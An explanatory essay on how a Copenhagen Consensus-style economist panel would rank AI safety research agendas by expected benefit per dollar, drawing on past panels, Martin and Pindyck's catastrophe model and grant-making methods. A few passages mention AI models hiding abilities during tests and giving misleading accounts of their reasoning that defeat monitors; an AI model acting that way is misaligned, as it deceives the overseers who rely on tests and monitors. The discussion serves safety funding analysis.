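# Ranking AI safety research agendas by expected benefit per dollar: what a Copenhagen Consensus-style panel would have to assume

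## How a Copenhagen Consensus panel works

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It divides into research agendas, which are lines of work with a shared aim and shared methods that a funder can support as a unit. A funder with a fixed sum to give away, say $100 million, might want to rank these agendas by expected benefit per dollar and fund them from the top down. The Copenhagen Consensus, a project founded by the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, has a well-known procedure for making such rankings. Since 2004, it has asked panels of eminent economists to rank ways of spending an imaginary budget on the world's problems, from malaria to civil war.

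Such a panel might compare these four agendas, among others. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether AI models could help someone do great damage, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, in the hope that people can check its workings as well as its answers. Security of model weights means protecting the files of numbers that make up a trained model from theft, since whoever copies them can run the model without its developer's controls. Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the aims people intend, even if the systems are far more capable than their makers.

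### From the question to the list

A round begins by asking a panel how best to spend a fixed budget. The first panel considered how governments could best advance global welfare, particularly in developing countries, with a hypothetical additional $50 billion. The budget has to be limited because a funder with unlimited money would not need a ranking, though critics thought this sum far too small. Panel member Nancy Stokey (2006), in *Giving Aid Effectively*, describes the goal as methodological: the organizers wanted to show that economists could compare projects as different as a health program and an irrigation scheme, and that they would largely agree.

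The panel then narrows the list of problems, as in 2003, when it cut 32 global problems to ten "challenges", according to Douglas Clement (2004), in *Setting Global Priorities*. For each challenge, the organizers commission an assessment paper (called a challenge paper in some rounds), whose author proposes a few concrete projects and estimates the costs and benefits of each. They also commission perspective papers from other specialists, who act as critics. According to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Background* page on the 2004 round, these critics were to review research that the assessment paper may have left out and offer other interpretations of its findings.

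Estimates from ten teams of authors can't be compared unless the teams use the same assumptions. *How to Spend $75 Billion to Make the World a Better Place* (Lomborg, 2013) sets out the common rules for the 2012 round. Authors were to discount future benefits at both 3% and 6% a year, and to value a disability-adjusted life year (one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death) at both $1,000 and $5,000. Panelists could then see which projects looked good only under the more generous assumptions.

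The panel reads the papers and comments, then questions their authors. In May 2004, eight economists who had already read ten assessment papers and twenty comments heard thirty specialists over five days in Copenhagen. Each day had a three-hour session in the morning and another in the afternoon. Stokey, one of the panelists, remembers making calculations over lunch. After the hearings, the panel met in private.

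Each member then ranks the proposals he or she feels able to judge, and the organizers take the median of the individual rankings as the panel's own. An outlier's distance from the median does not affect the result. In 2012, Finn Kydland ranked third a plan to make emptying latrines and septic tanks a viable business, while the panel ranked it 21st. In a commentary that Lomborg prints with the results, Kydland points out that the plan would have finished in the same place if he had ranked it 20th.

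Panel members use the calculated benefit-cost ratios as a guide but do not have to follow them. In 2004 free trade had a higher ratio than HIV/AIDS control, but the panel ranked HIV/AIDS first and trade third. Stokey explained to Clement that some countries might more or less collapse from the epidemic within five to ten years, whereas the gains from trade could wait. Members also corrected the papers' figures where lives had been valued too low or where nobody had studied the costs. Stokey remarks that if the figures had been accurate, the panel and its week of discussion would have been unnecessary, since anyone can sort a column of numbers. The numbers for AI safety would be much rougher, so the ranking would depend more on the members' corrections.

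Last, the panel allocates the budget. In 2008 it went down the list, funding each project at its author's estimated cost until the money ran out. The thirteenth project, tuberculosis treatment, would have cost $1 billion a year but received only the remaining $419 million.

### Four economic terms

The *benefit-cost ratio* (BCR) of a project is the present value of its expected benefits divided by the present value of its costs. Stokey illustrates it with five projects that cost $10 million each and bring benefits of $120 million, $8 million, $200 million, $30 million and $90 million. Their ratios are 12, 0.8, 20, 3 and 9. The project at 0.8 costs more than it returns, so nobody should fund it, and a funder with $20 million should fund the projects with ratios of 20 and 12. For research, it matters that expected benefits are weighted by probability. A $10 million research grant with a 10%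 chance of producing $500 million in benefits and a 90% chance of producing nothing has expected benefits of $50 million and a BCR of 5.

Calculating present value requires a *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less than present ones. At 5%, $100 received three years from now is worth $86.38 today. The choice of rate makes little difference over three years, but over a century it can determine whether a proposal's benefits exceed its costs. The three climate proposals before the 2004 panel had BCRs of 2.1, 1.8 and 3.8 at the 0% rate their author favored, but 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 at 3%. Most of the panel used 5%.

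To compare projects that save lives with projects that raise incomes, economists use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people will each pay $100 to escape a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, the VSL is $1 million. Many of the 2004 papers valued a year of life at a year's average income, usually about $1,000. The panel quickly agreed that this was far too low and turned to evidence on what people pay for safety, such as cars with airbags, which suggested about five times annual income for each year of life. At a discount rate of 5%, that comes to roughly $100,000 for a life saved in a poor country. The change raised the estimated benefits of every project that mainly saved lives, and Stokey credits this shared view of the value of life with much of the panel's agreement on the top-ranked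 projects.

*Marginal benefit* is the extra benefit from the next dollar, given what is already being spent. If the first $10 million for an agenda brings $200 million in benefits and the second $10 million brings $50 million, the average BCR for the full $20 million is 12.5, but a funder who provides the second $10 million gets a BCR of 5. These ratios go out of date as others spend. In 2015 Lomborg's economists estimated that extending mobile-phone coverage would return $17 per dollar. By 2023 most countries had much better coverage, and the economists judged that further investment would very likely return less than $15.

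### The global rounds and what followed

The Copenhagen Consensus has held three global rounds in the form just described.

| | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $50 billion | $75 billion over four years | $75 billion over four years |
| Panel | 8 economists | 8 economists | 5 economists |
| Proposals | 38 | more than 30 | 39 |
| Ranked | 17 | 30 | 30 |
| Funded within the budget | 4 | 13 | 16 |
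| First place | Control of HIV/AIDS | Vitamin A and zinc supplements for children | Bundled measures against undernutrition in preschoolers |

The sources disagree about the number of proposals in 2004. The press release that Copenhagen Consensus (2005) published gives 38, as does Clement, while the economist Jeffrey Sachs gives 32 in *Seeking a global solution*. The panel's allocations that year also don't quite match its budget. It assigned $27 billion to HIV/AIDS, $12 billion to micronutrients and $13 billion to malaria, a total of $52 billion, with free trade costing almost nothing. The mismatch hardly matters for an exercise in setting priorities.

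Feeding children and treating infectious disease ranked high every time. Large, immediate cuts in carbon emissions ranked low in 2004 and 2008, which made the project controversial and drew attention to who had picked the panels. The organizers also convened narrower panels, on climate in 2009 and on HIV in 2011.

*Situating Bjørn Lomborg in the History of Climate Politics* (Olsen and Andersen, 2025) reports that the project became the Copenhagen Consensus Center in 2006, with money from the Danish government, and registered as a nonprofit in the United States in 2008. A new Danish government cut the funding in 2012, and the Center has since relied mainly on private donations. Its work has largely shifted to single countries and to the United Nations' development goals. Its project list includes Bangladesh, Haiti, Ghana, Malawi and two Indian states. In Ghana, a panel of seven economists,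 including Kydland, spent three days questioning the authors, much as in the global rounds.

The Center dropped the ranking in its largest recent project, from 2023. Its economists looked for policies in the poorer half of the world with a BCR above 15 and found twelve. Together, these would cost about $41 billion and save 4.2 million lives each year. Lomborg (2026) still urges governments to adopt these twelve first, and puts their average return at more than $50 per dollar.

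The Center does not appear to have ranked AI risk. Its 2004, 2008 and 2012 lists include no AI proposals, AI is absent from its twelve policies of 2023, and its project list shows no exercise on the subject. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have come closer. Their October 2025 report explores what must be true for the benefits of different ways of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify their costs. That question is about whether to spend at all, and a funder could answer it without ranking the agendas.

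### The proposals that panels left out

The rule most relevant to AI safety is that a panel did not rank a proposal if it found the information "too sparse to allow a judgment to be made". All three global panels stated this rule in the same words and added that some of the excluded proposals might prove valuable after further study. An unranked proposal therefore differs from one ranked last. The climate proposals of 2004 came last because the panel had figures for them and thought those figures poor.

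The 2004 panel used the rule to exclude 21 of its 38 proposals from the ranking. The Copenhagen Consensus results statement gives the reasons by topic. The panel excluded four of the five governance proposals because the cost of reform would depend on each country's institutions, and it had too little information to estimate that cost. It excluded every education proposal on similar grounds. The panel accepted that civil war does enormous harm, even more than people generally assume. It said that measures to reduce this harm would rank very high if it could be confident they would succeed, but it was not persuaded that the proposed measures would.

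The panel did not rank a plan to prevent financial crises by creating a new kind of bond, linked to a basket of emerging-market currencies. Its author estimated costs of $0.5 billion a year and benefits of $107 billion, for a BCR of 214, several times that of the HIV/AIDS program. But nobody had tried anything like it. Stokey, who took a leading part in judging the plan, concluded that it might bring enormous gains at negligible cost or might achieve nothing, so the true ratio could be zero. The top-ranked programs had smaller claimed ratios but a track record. A project in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal had already shown that the malaria package worked, and Thailand's condom campaign had done the same for part of the HIV/AIDS program.

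In 2008 the panel left out every proposal on terrorism for lack of evidence, although it called the paper innovative. Exclusions had become rarer by 2012. After the panel merged overlapping proposals that year, 37 remained, and it left seven unranked. Three of these concerned armed conflict, and the panel objected to them on different grounds, saying that the problem was largely political and not a lack of money. Lomborg's *Introduction* reports the assessment paper's calculation that spending $56 billion on preventing conflicts would bring at least $606 billion in benefits, a BCR of about 11.

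The catastrophes that most concern funders of the four AI safety agendas (a mass-casualty event, a loss of human control over AI systems, or human extinction) have not happened, so nobody can count the disasters an earlier grant prevented. Security of model weights would probably come closest to passing, because companies and governments have long experience of guarding valuable files, suppliers can quote prices, and a developer can hire people to attack its defenses and see whether they hold. But an author would still have to guess what a thief would do with the weights. An author writing on dangerous-capability evaluations could report what each test costs and whether its result led a developer to delay or change a model, but would have to guess what harm the delay averted. An author writing on interpretability could show that a method finds faults researchers have planted in a model, but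 would have to make more guesses, about whether it finds real faults in time and whether anyone acts on them. Alignment theory is in much the same position as the currency bonds. Its possible benefit is larger than that of anything else on the list, but there is no record from which to judge the chance of getting it.

A panel as strict as the 2004 one would thus probably rank one or two of the four agendas and give the funder no advice on the others. The 2012 panel was more lenient. It ranked a proposed new type of toilet 24th despite calling the analysis highly speculative, and it included in its budget research on an HIV vaccine whose success, if it came, might be decades away. A later panel can also rank a proposal that an earlier one left out. The 2004 panel saw a good case on its face for peacekeeping forces in countries emerging from civil war but thought it had too little information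 to rank them. The 2008 panel had a new assessment paper and ranked peacekeeping 18th. By then there was evidence on peacekeeping from actual wars and deployments, and a paper on AI safety could not offer evidence of that kind. To rank all four agendas, the panel would have to accept experts' estimates of the chance of success in place of a record of past successes.

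## When ranking by benefit per dollar picks the best set of projects

In 2008 the Copenhagen panel worked down its list and paid for each project until the money ran out. This procedure gives the largest total benefit the budget allows if (1) the funder can pay for any fraction of a project, (2) each dollar spent on a project, up to its full cost, brings the same benefit as any other dollar spent on that project, and (3) the benefit of one project does not depend on which others the funder chooses.

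To prove this, suppose a plan gives a dollar to a project with a benefit-cost ratio of 6 while a project with a ratio of 9 still has room for it. Moving that dollar to the second project adds $3 of benefit. Any plan that departs from the ranked list, except by choosing differently among projects with equal ratios, contains a dollar like that one, so it can't be the best plan. Research grants violate all three conditions to some degree, so a panel on AI safety would have to assume that the violations are small or correct for them.

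### Projects that come in lumps

Suppose a funder has $100 million and three projects to choose from, each of which yields nothing unless fully funded. Project A costs $60 million and yields $600 million in benefits, a ratio of 10. Project B costs $50 million and yields $450 million, a ratio of 9. Project C also costs $50 million and yields $440 million, a ratio of 8.8. A funder who works down the list pays for A and has $40 million left, which is too little for either B or C, so the total benefit is $600 million. Funding B and C instead would have used the whole budget and yielded $890 million.

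If the funder could buy four-fifths of B with the leftover $40 million, following the list would give the best result, a total benefit of $960 million. The loss from following the list can therefore never exceed the benefit of the first project that doesn't fit. When every project is small compared with the budget, that loss is small too. The Copenhagen panels came close to the case where projects can be partly funded. When the 2008 panel funded about two-fifths of the cost of tuberculosis treatment, it could reasonably expect about two-fifths of the benefit, since a smaller program treats fewer patients.

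A $100 million budget for AI safety would leave less room. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, runs on a single grant of $36 million, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Three grants of that size would exceed the budget. Such grants can be partly divided, since a research group can usually do something useful with half the money by hiring fewer people. Security of model weights is probably harder to divide, because a thief can still get in through a poorly defended network even if the data center has excellent guards.

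Lumps are the easiest of the three problems to fix. Four projects give 16 combinations, including funding none, and a panel can add up the benefits of each combination it can afford. Thirty projects, the number ranked in both 2008 and 2012, give more than a billion combinations, but a computer can search them.

### Returns that fall as spending grows

An agenda's first few million dollars tend to go to its best researchers and most promising experiments, so further funding produces less benefit per dollar. Suppose agenda X produces $15 of benefit per dollar on its first $30 million and $3 per dollar on the next $70 million, while agenda Y produces $6 per dollar on anything up to $100 million. In an assessment paper that costs each agenda at $100 million, X would have a benefit-cost ratio of 6.6 and Y a ratio of 6. A funder with $100 million who relied on those ratios would give it all to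 X, for a benefit of $660 million. Giving $30 million to X and $70 million to Y would produce $870 million.

The remedy is to rank slices of agendas. X's first slice comes first at 15, then Y at 6, then the rest of X at 3. If the slices are thin enough, each dollar goes to the agenda where it adds the most benefit, and all the funded agendas have equal marginal benefits when the money runs out. This requires a separate estimate of how quickly returns fall. A common guess is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same benefit.

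The return on each added dollar can also rise at first. Two researchers without a computing budget may achieve almost nothing, so a funder who looked only at the next dollar would never fund the project. The panel has to estimate the return on the smallest useful version of such a project as a whole.

### Projects that change each other's value

Suppose that failures in an AI system would do $1 billion in expected harm, and that two safeguards, working independently, would each stop half of those failures. Each safeguard costs $50 million and, judged alone, prevents $500 million in harm, or $10 for every dollar spent. Together they stop 75% of failures and prevent $750 million in harm, because the second safeguard can stop only half of the failures that the first misses. A panel that added the two separate figures would expect to prevent the full $1 billion.

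This can lead a funder to the wrong choice. Suppose a third project, on an unrelated problem, costs $50 million and yields $350 million in benefits. It ranks below both safeguards, with a ratio of 7, but a funder with $100 million would do better to buy one safeguard and the third project, for a total benefit of $850 million, than both safeguards.

The 75% figure also depends on the safeguards failing independently. Together they would stop only 50% of failures if both miss the same half, but 100% if each stops exactly what the other misses. Separate assessment papers on the two safeguards could be accurate and still leave the panel unable to determine where in that range the pair falls. Two monitoring methods that both rely on a model's written account of its reasoning would probably fail together, because a misleading account would defeat both.

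Ranking projects one at a time can overrate substitutes, which lower each other's value, and underrate complements, which raise it. For example, a dangerous-capability evaluation prevents no harm if nobody acts on it, and an office with the power to halt dangerous releases can do little without evaluations to identify them. Suppose the evaluation costs $20 million, the office costs $30 million, and they prevent $600 million in harm together but none separately. Judged one at a time, each has a benefit-cost ratio of zero and ranks last, but the pair returns $12 per dollar. The natural remedy is to rank the pair as a single project, much as the 2012 panel did with a bundle of nutrition measures, which it ranked first.

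Bundling becomes harder when all the agendas affect one another's value. Interpretability could make evaluations more valuable by showing whether a model is hiding an ability during a test. Weight security protects the value of safeguards that a developer builds into its own service, since a stolen copy runs without them. Alignment theory and interpretability look like substitutes if either alone might ensure that an AI system has the aims its developers intended, but like complements if interpretability researchers can use theory to decide what to search for. Nobody has measured these effects, and a panel that adds up the four agendas' benefits in effect assumes they are all zero.

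### Projects against different catastrophes

Even projects that deal with unrelated catastrophes can't safely be judged separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that the value of averting one catastrophe depends on the others, because all of them, and the cost of averting them, affect how much people have left to live on. For example, a vaccine stockpile doesn't change the chance of a nuclear attack, but its value still depends on the threat of one.

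Their simplest case has two catastrophes that will certainly strike on a known future date unless society averts them. Each halves consumption, so together they would cut it to a quarter. Under their assumptions, society would give up at most 40% of its consumption, today and on that date, to avert one catastrophe, and at most 60% to avert both. The limit for both is less than 80% because someone who has already given up 40% feels a further sacrifice more keenly.

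Now suppose each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption to avert. Either one is worth averting on its own, since averting it is worth 40% of consumption. But once society has committed to averting one, averting the other is worth only a third of the remaining consumption (20 of the remaining 60 percentage points), which is less than the 35% it costs. Society therefore does best by averting exactly one. Averting both is still better than averting neither, so comparing only those two options would miss the best one.

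In the full model, catastrophes of each type arrive at random, at a known average rate, and each one permanently lowers consumption by a random fraction. The benefit of averting type *i* is *w*ᵢ, the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever to be rid of it. The cost is *τ*ᵢ, the permanent tax on consumption that would pay for averting it. Risk aversion, written η, measures how much more an extra dollar is worth to people when they become poorer. If η is 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them.

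Martin and Pindyck convert these shares into units of welfare:

*B*ᵢ = (1 − *w*ᵢ)^(1 − η) − 1 and *K*ᵢ = (1 − *τ*ᵢ)^(1 − η) − 1

For η above 1, society should then choose the set of catastrophes to avert that makes this fraction as large as possible:

(1 + the sum of the *B*ᵢ) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*ᵢ))

They summarize the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". If society is going to avert catastrophe 1, it should therefore also avert catastrophe 2 only if *B*₂/*K*₂ is greater than 1 + *B*₁, whereas the ordinary test requires only that the ratio be greater than 1. The ratio required of the second project rises with the benefit of the first.

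One of their examples has three catastrophes. The first has a benefit *B* of 1 and a cost *K* of 0.5, and the other two each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Averting only the first scores 1.33, averting only one of the others scores 1.28, and averting all three scores 1.37. Averting only the second and third scores highest, at 1.41, so a government that began with the most valuable single project would never arrive at the best set.

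A ranked list would work well here, however. The ratio *B*/*K* is 2 for the first catastrophe and 2.4 for each of the others, so the list puts the right two on top. Continuing down the list just because the next ratio is above 1 would be a mistake. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, the order itself is wrong. One catastrophe has a benefit of 8 and a cost of 0.4, and another has a benefit of 36 and a cost of 4. The ratios are 20 and 9, yet society does best by averting only the second. As with projects A, B and C, this happens because society must avert a catastrophe completely or not at all. If it could pay to remove part of the risk at a proportional cost, it would avert the first catastrophe fully and cut the rate of the second by about 37%.

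With such divisible projects, ranking by ratio works again if cost is measured as the logarithm of 1 + *K*. Society should fully avert every catastrophe whose ratio is above a cutoff, partly avert at most one other (barring ties), and leave the rest alone. The 2008 panel did nearly the same with its thirteen funded projects, but its cutoff was set by a fixed budget. In the model, the cutoff rises with the benefits of averting the other catastrophes that society chooses to avert.

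Martin and Pindyck also try the rule on seven real catastrophes, using figures they describe as rough. Dividing the benefit of averting each catastrophe by the cost of averting it gives the ratios below.

| Catastrophe | Arrivals per century | Average loss of consumption | *B*/*K* at η = 2 | *B*/*K* at η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2 | 17% | 9.3, avert | 32.5, avert |
| Floods | 17 | 1% | 3.2, avert | 5.7, avert |
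| Nuclear terrorism | 4 | 6% | 3.1, avert | 6.1, avert |
| Storms | 14 | 1% | 2.6, avert | 4.7, leave |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 3% | 1.6, avert | 2.9, leave |
| Climate | 0.4 | 20% | 1.2, leave | 6.2, avert |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 1% | 1.1, leave | 2.1, leave |

Every ratio is above 1, so a panel that judged each catastrophe alone would avert all seven. In the model, the best choice is to avert five at the lower level of risk aversion and four at the higher. In both cases these are the catastrophes with the highest ratios, so ranking by ratio still picks the best set, but with a cutoff above 1. The order changes with risk aversion (η). A climate catastrophe moves from sixth place to second at the higher level because it is rare but very large, and higher risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst losses.

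The effect on the cutoff hardly matters for a budget of $100 million, which is roughly a millionth of what the world produces in a year. Spending it on one agenda would not make people noticeably poorer when they paid for the next. Martin and Pindyck agree that the ordinary rule works for small projects, as long as there are not too many. If averting each of a large number of small catastrophes were worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, society should avert only 17 of them at η = 2. Governments could spend enough for the rule to fail. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture, cites a model by the economist Charles Jones that in some versions justifies spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk, and in its main version more than 8%.

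Risk aversion could affect the ranking even for a small grant. Evaluations and weight security would help prevent mass-casualty events, among other things, while the main case for alignment theory is that it would help prevent a loss of human control, which could be far worse. A more risk-averse panel would give more weight to the larger catastrophe. Two members who disagreed about risk aversion (η) could therefore rank these agendas differently even if they agreed on every probability and cost.

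### Whether the order holds at any budget

Sachs objected in 2004 that a budget of $50 billion was a tiny fraction of the world's income, and that such a small budget favored cheap, specific projects over bolder, larger ones. He thought this explained why climate change came last and why broad health services ranked below programs against single diseases. Lomborg replied that the sum was realistic, even optimistic, given how often rich countries fail to deliver the aid they promise. He added that the list would still show where to spend first if the budget were larger.

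Lomborg's second reply depends on projects being divisible and their benefits being additive. If both conditions hold, a funder with a larger budget still funds everything it would have funded with a smaller one, then continues down the list. Diminishing returns are not a problem as long as the list ranks increments of funding rather than whole projects. The reply fails when projects must be funded in full or not at all, as projects A, B and C show.

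| Budget | Best set | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | B | $450 million |
| $60 million | A | $600 million |
| $100 million | B and C | $890 million |
| $110 million | A and B | $1,050 million |
| $160 million | A, B and C | $1,490 million |

The best set is Project A alone at a budget of $60 million, excludes Project A at $100 million, and includes it again at $110 million. So no single ranking of the three projects gives the best set at every budget.

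Sachs's point about health services concerns complements. The background papers had warned that programs against single diseases need better health services to work. If so, the programs' ratios depended on services that the budget had not paid for, and a larger budget could have bought both. His explanation of the climate result is weaker, because the climate proposals' costs exceeded their benefits at the discount rates most of the panel preferred, and extra money would not have changed that.

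He could have made a further objection, which Lomborg's reply doesn't answer. The authors knew the budget when they chose what to propose, and few people will write up a $300 billion project for a panel with $50 billion. A larger budget might have brought in better proposals.

The size of the budget is very uncertain in AI safety. In September 2026, Stan linked the next $40 billion a year for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety research, to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Coefficient Giving also supports other causes, but even a small part of that sum would be many times $100 million. An agenda that could make very good use of $30 million might have no sensible use for $1 billion, so a list drawn up for a $100 million budget would be little help in deciding how to spend a much larger one.

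### Asking for curves in place of ranks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety work, already asks its evaluators for more than a ranking. It organizes grant rounds for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn using a method it calls the S-process (S for "simulation"). The evaluators, called recommenders, draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. They discuss the applications and revise their curves during the round. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct his next dollar.

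An algorithm then turns the curves into grants. Suppose a recommender has $10 million to direct and two applicants, a security team and a theory group. On her curves, the security team's first $3 million is worth 10 points per dollar, its next $3 million 6 points, and anything more 2 points. The theory group's first $4 million is worth 8 points per dollar and its next $4 million 5 points. The algorithm gives the first $3 million to the security team (at 10 points per dollar), the next $4 million to the theory group (at 8), and the last $3 million to the security team (at 6). The security team ends up with $6 million and the theory group with $4 million, whereas a ranked list would have shown only that the security team came first.

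With several recommenders, the curves also show how one person's grant changes the value of another's. If a colleague has already given the security team $3 million, our recommender values her next dollar there at only 6 points, so she would do better to start with the theory group. This keeps recommenders from paying twice for an applicant's most valuable work.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders, six on a main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. The fund had expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in grants, but it recommended $34.33 million. It had planned for the freedom track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but that track directed $13.99 million. For 2026 the fund estimated a total of $20 million to $40 million, including separate rounds for climate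 change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

The tracks often recommended very different sums for the same organization. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long known for work on alignment theory, the freedom track recommended $1,561,000, the main track $46,000 and the fairness track nothing. For SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous sequences, the main track recommended $1,423,000 and the freedom track $77,000. These gaps probably overstate the disagreement, because a track that rated an applicant highly may still have recommended a small sum if another track had already funded the most valuable part of the applicant's work.

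For a panel on AI safety, curves would completely solve the problem of falling returns and, because a grant can be any size, partly solve the problem of lumps. They would also make the budget less important, since a funder who receives twice the expected money can read further along the same curves without reconvening the panel. The recommenders do not have to put a dollar value on a catastrophe, because the algorithm uses only the value of one grant relative to another. As a result, a funder can't learn from the curves alone whether the last dollar would have done more good against malaria.

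The method still handles rising returns badly. The software does not let a curve go up, so a recommender can't record that a project's first $2 million would be wasted unless another $3 million followed. Recommenders also can't move money between separate rounds. Those in the 2026 climate round could not fund an AI project that they thought more valuable, and those in the AI round could not fund a climate project.

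The largest gap is interaction between projects, because each curve shows how an applicant's value depends on its own funding but not on what other applicants receive. If two recommenders each backed one of the independent safeguards described earlier, each would record the full value of that safeguard as if the other safeguard did not exist. The algorithm can't correct for this, but recommenders can lower a curve by hand if they notice that someone else is paying for similar work, and their discussions give them a chance to notice.

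Lightcone Commons, a newer grant platform that grew out of the S-process, has the same limitation. Its developers' earlier algorithms have distributed more than $100 million. Evaluators enter what *Lightcone Commons* calls a funding order, in which they fund the best project until the next dollar would do as much good at the second best, and then continue from there. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* tells organizations submitting several applications to make sure all of them could sensibly receive money at once. If two are mutually exclusive, different funders might each pay for one, and the platform would have no way to resolve the conflict.

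A panel with only four agendas could account for interactions between them by estimating the value of each agenda alone and of each of the eleven combinations of two or more, at a few levels of funding. The arithmetic would be easy, but members would have to estimate, for example, how much interpretability adds once evaluations are in place, when they have little evidence of what either achieves alone.

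## How earlier panels valued research with uncertain results

Copenhagen Consensus panels have ranked research that might fail. They considered research on cooling the planet in 2009 and 2012, and on an HIV vaccine in 2011 and 2012. Papers written for the panels calculated a research program's benefit-cost ratio in two ways, either by valuing the option to use a new technology or by valuing the earlier arrival of a discovery that would have come anyway.

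### Research on reflecting sunlight

In 2009 the Copenhagen Consensus Center asked five economists how to spend up to $250 billion a year for ten years on reducing the harm from climate change. Its *Copenhagen Consensus on Climate* lists the 15 options the panel ranked. The top four were research on whitening clouds over the sea, on energy technology, on putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, and on storing carbon dioxide, in that order. Three global carbon taxes came last.

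Whiter clouds and stratospheric particles both reflect sunlight back into space before it warms the ground. Volcanoes do this naturally, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about 0.5°C. The panel thought that reflecting sunlight could be crucial in an unlikely emergency because it would work quickly. It also thought that research would reveal the limits and dangers of this approach sooner.

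The figures came from *An Analysis of Climate Engineering as a Response to Climate Change*, by J. Eric Bickel, an operations researcher, and Lee Lane, a policy analyst. They used an economic model called DICE, which adds up the damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions. They ran it with and without sunlight reflection starting in 2025 and compared the savings with the direct cost of the reflection. The ratio of savings to cost was about 25 for stratospheric particles and about 5,000 for whiter clouds.

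These ratios are for using the technologies, but the panel was ranking research on them. Bickel and Lane inferred that if use would bring such large net benefits, it must be worth paying to find out whether use is possible. They suggested spending an average of $750 million a year on research, including some on removing carbon dioxide from the air. They did not estimate the chance that the research would succeed. They wrote that a probabilistic analysis was clearly needed, but that it would have been hard to keep consistent with the other papers and that too little was known.

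The benefit-cost ratio of using a technology can be a poor guide to the value of researching it. Suppose two technologies would each bring $5 trillion in benefits, but one would cost $1 billion to use and the other $200 billion. Their ratios are 5,000 and 25, but their net gains are $4,999 billion and $4,800 billion, so a $1 billion research program that delivered the second would be almost as good as one that delivered the first.

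Two reviewers, Roger Pielke and Anne Smith (not the panel member Vernon Smith), criticized the paper. In *Geoengineering Give and Take* (2009), Pielke doubted that its authors believed their own ratios, since anyone who did would recommend using the technologies at once. That is a little unfair, because the ratios assume that sunlight reflection works as modeled. Nobody knew whether it would, so it was consistent to recommend research first. His other charge, "precision without accuracy", is harder to answer. Pielke also supported more research, but because so little was known, and he considered the ratios irrelevant. A panel that agreed with him could fund the research but would have no figure to rank it by.

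The climate scientist Alan Robock objected in a 2009 commentary that the paper left out the costs of many side effects. Particles in the stratosphere could prolong the ozone hole by decades and reduce monsoon rains over China and India. Whitening clouds over the South Atlantic could cause severe drought in the Amazon. If people stopped reflecting sunlight while greenhouse gas levels remained high, the planet would warm very fast.

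Robock also argued that a small injection of particles would change the climate too little for anyone to tell its effect from ordinary weather. Only a large injection would give a measurable result, and that would amount to using the technology. If he is right, funding the research means accepting some of the technology's risk, which matters for any research meant to inform a later decision.

### How the ratio for research reached 1,000

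*Climate Change, Climate Engineering R&D* (Bickel and Lane 2012), written for the 2012 panel, did calculate a benefit-cost ratio for research and included a range of side effects. It assumed that governments want to keep warming below 2°C and, without research, would have to do so entirely by cutting emissions. Research would let them learn how much harm reflecting sunlight does, then make smaller cuts (or none) and reflect enough sunlight to stay below the limit.

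The table shows totals in trillions of 2005 dollars for the case with moderate emissions cuts. Each total includes climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and, where it applies, the cost and side effects of reflecting sunlight. The table gives the size of the side effects as the share of world output lost when reflection offsets a doubling of carbon dioxide. The last row follows from the paper's figures but does not appear in the paper.

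| Size of side effects | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of strict cuts alone | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Total cost of moderate cuts alone | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Total cost of moderate cuts plus reflection | 16.0 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 20.7 |
| Gain compared with strict cuts | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Gain compared with moderate cuts | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | −1.2 |

Bickel and Lane divided the gain compared with strict emissions cuts by the cost of the research. Two scientists had estimated that cost at about $500 million over ten years, and Bickel and Lane multiplied it by ten, to $5 billion, to be cautious. A gain of $9.2 trillion gives a ratio of about 1,840, and a gain of $4.5 trillion gives about 900. If governments made no emissions cuts, the ratios ranged from 247 to 2,107. They rounded the whole range to 1,000.

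Much of this benefit depends on which policy sunlight reflection is compared with. In the DICE model, keeping warming below 2°C by emissions cuts alone costs more than letting the planet warm unchecked ($25.2 trillion against $22.5 trillion), so part of the benefit is the saving from dropping that policy. If governments would otherwise have made moderate cuts and accepted more warming, the largest gain from reflection falls from $9.2 trillion to $3.5 trillion, and at the highest level of side effects reflection does more harm than good.

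Anne Smith had suggested a value-of-information analysis instead, which estimates how much better a decision is likely to turn out if the decision maker learns something first. The table allows a rough version. Suppose the four levels of side effects are equally likely and governments would otherwise make moderate cuts. After the research, they would reflect sunlight in the first three cases and refrain in the fourth, for an average gain of $1.45 trillion. If they would never have used the technology without the research, the research is worth all of that, or 290 times its cost. If they would have used it regardless, they would have gained an average of $1.15 trillion without the research. The research is then worth only the $0.3 trillion it saves by stopping them in the fourth case, or 60 times its cost.

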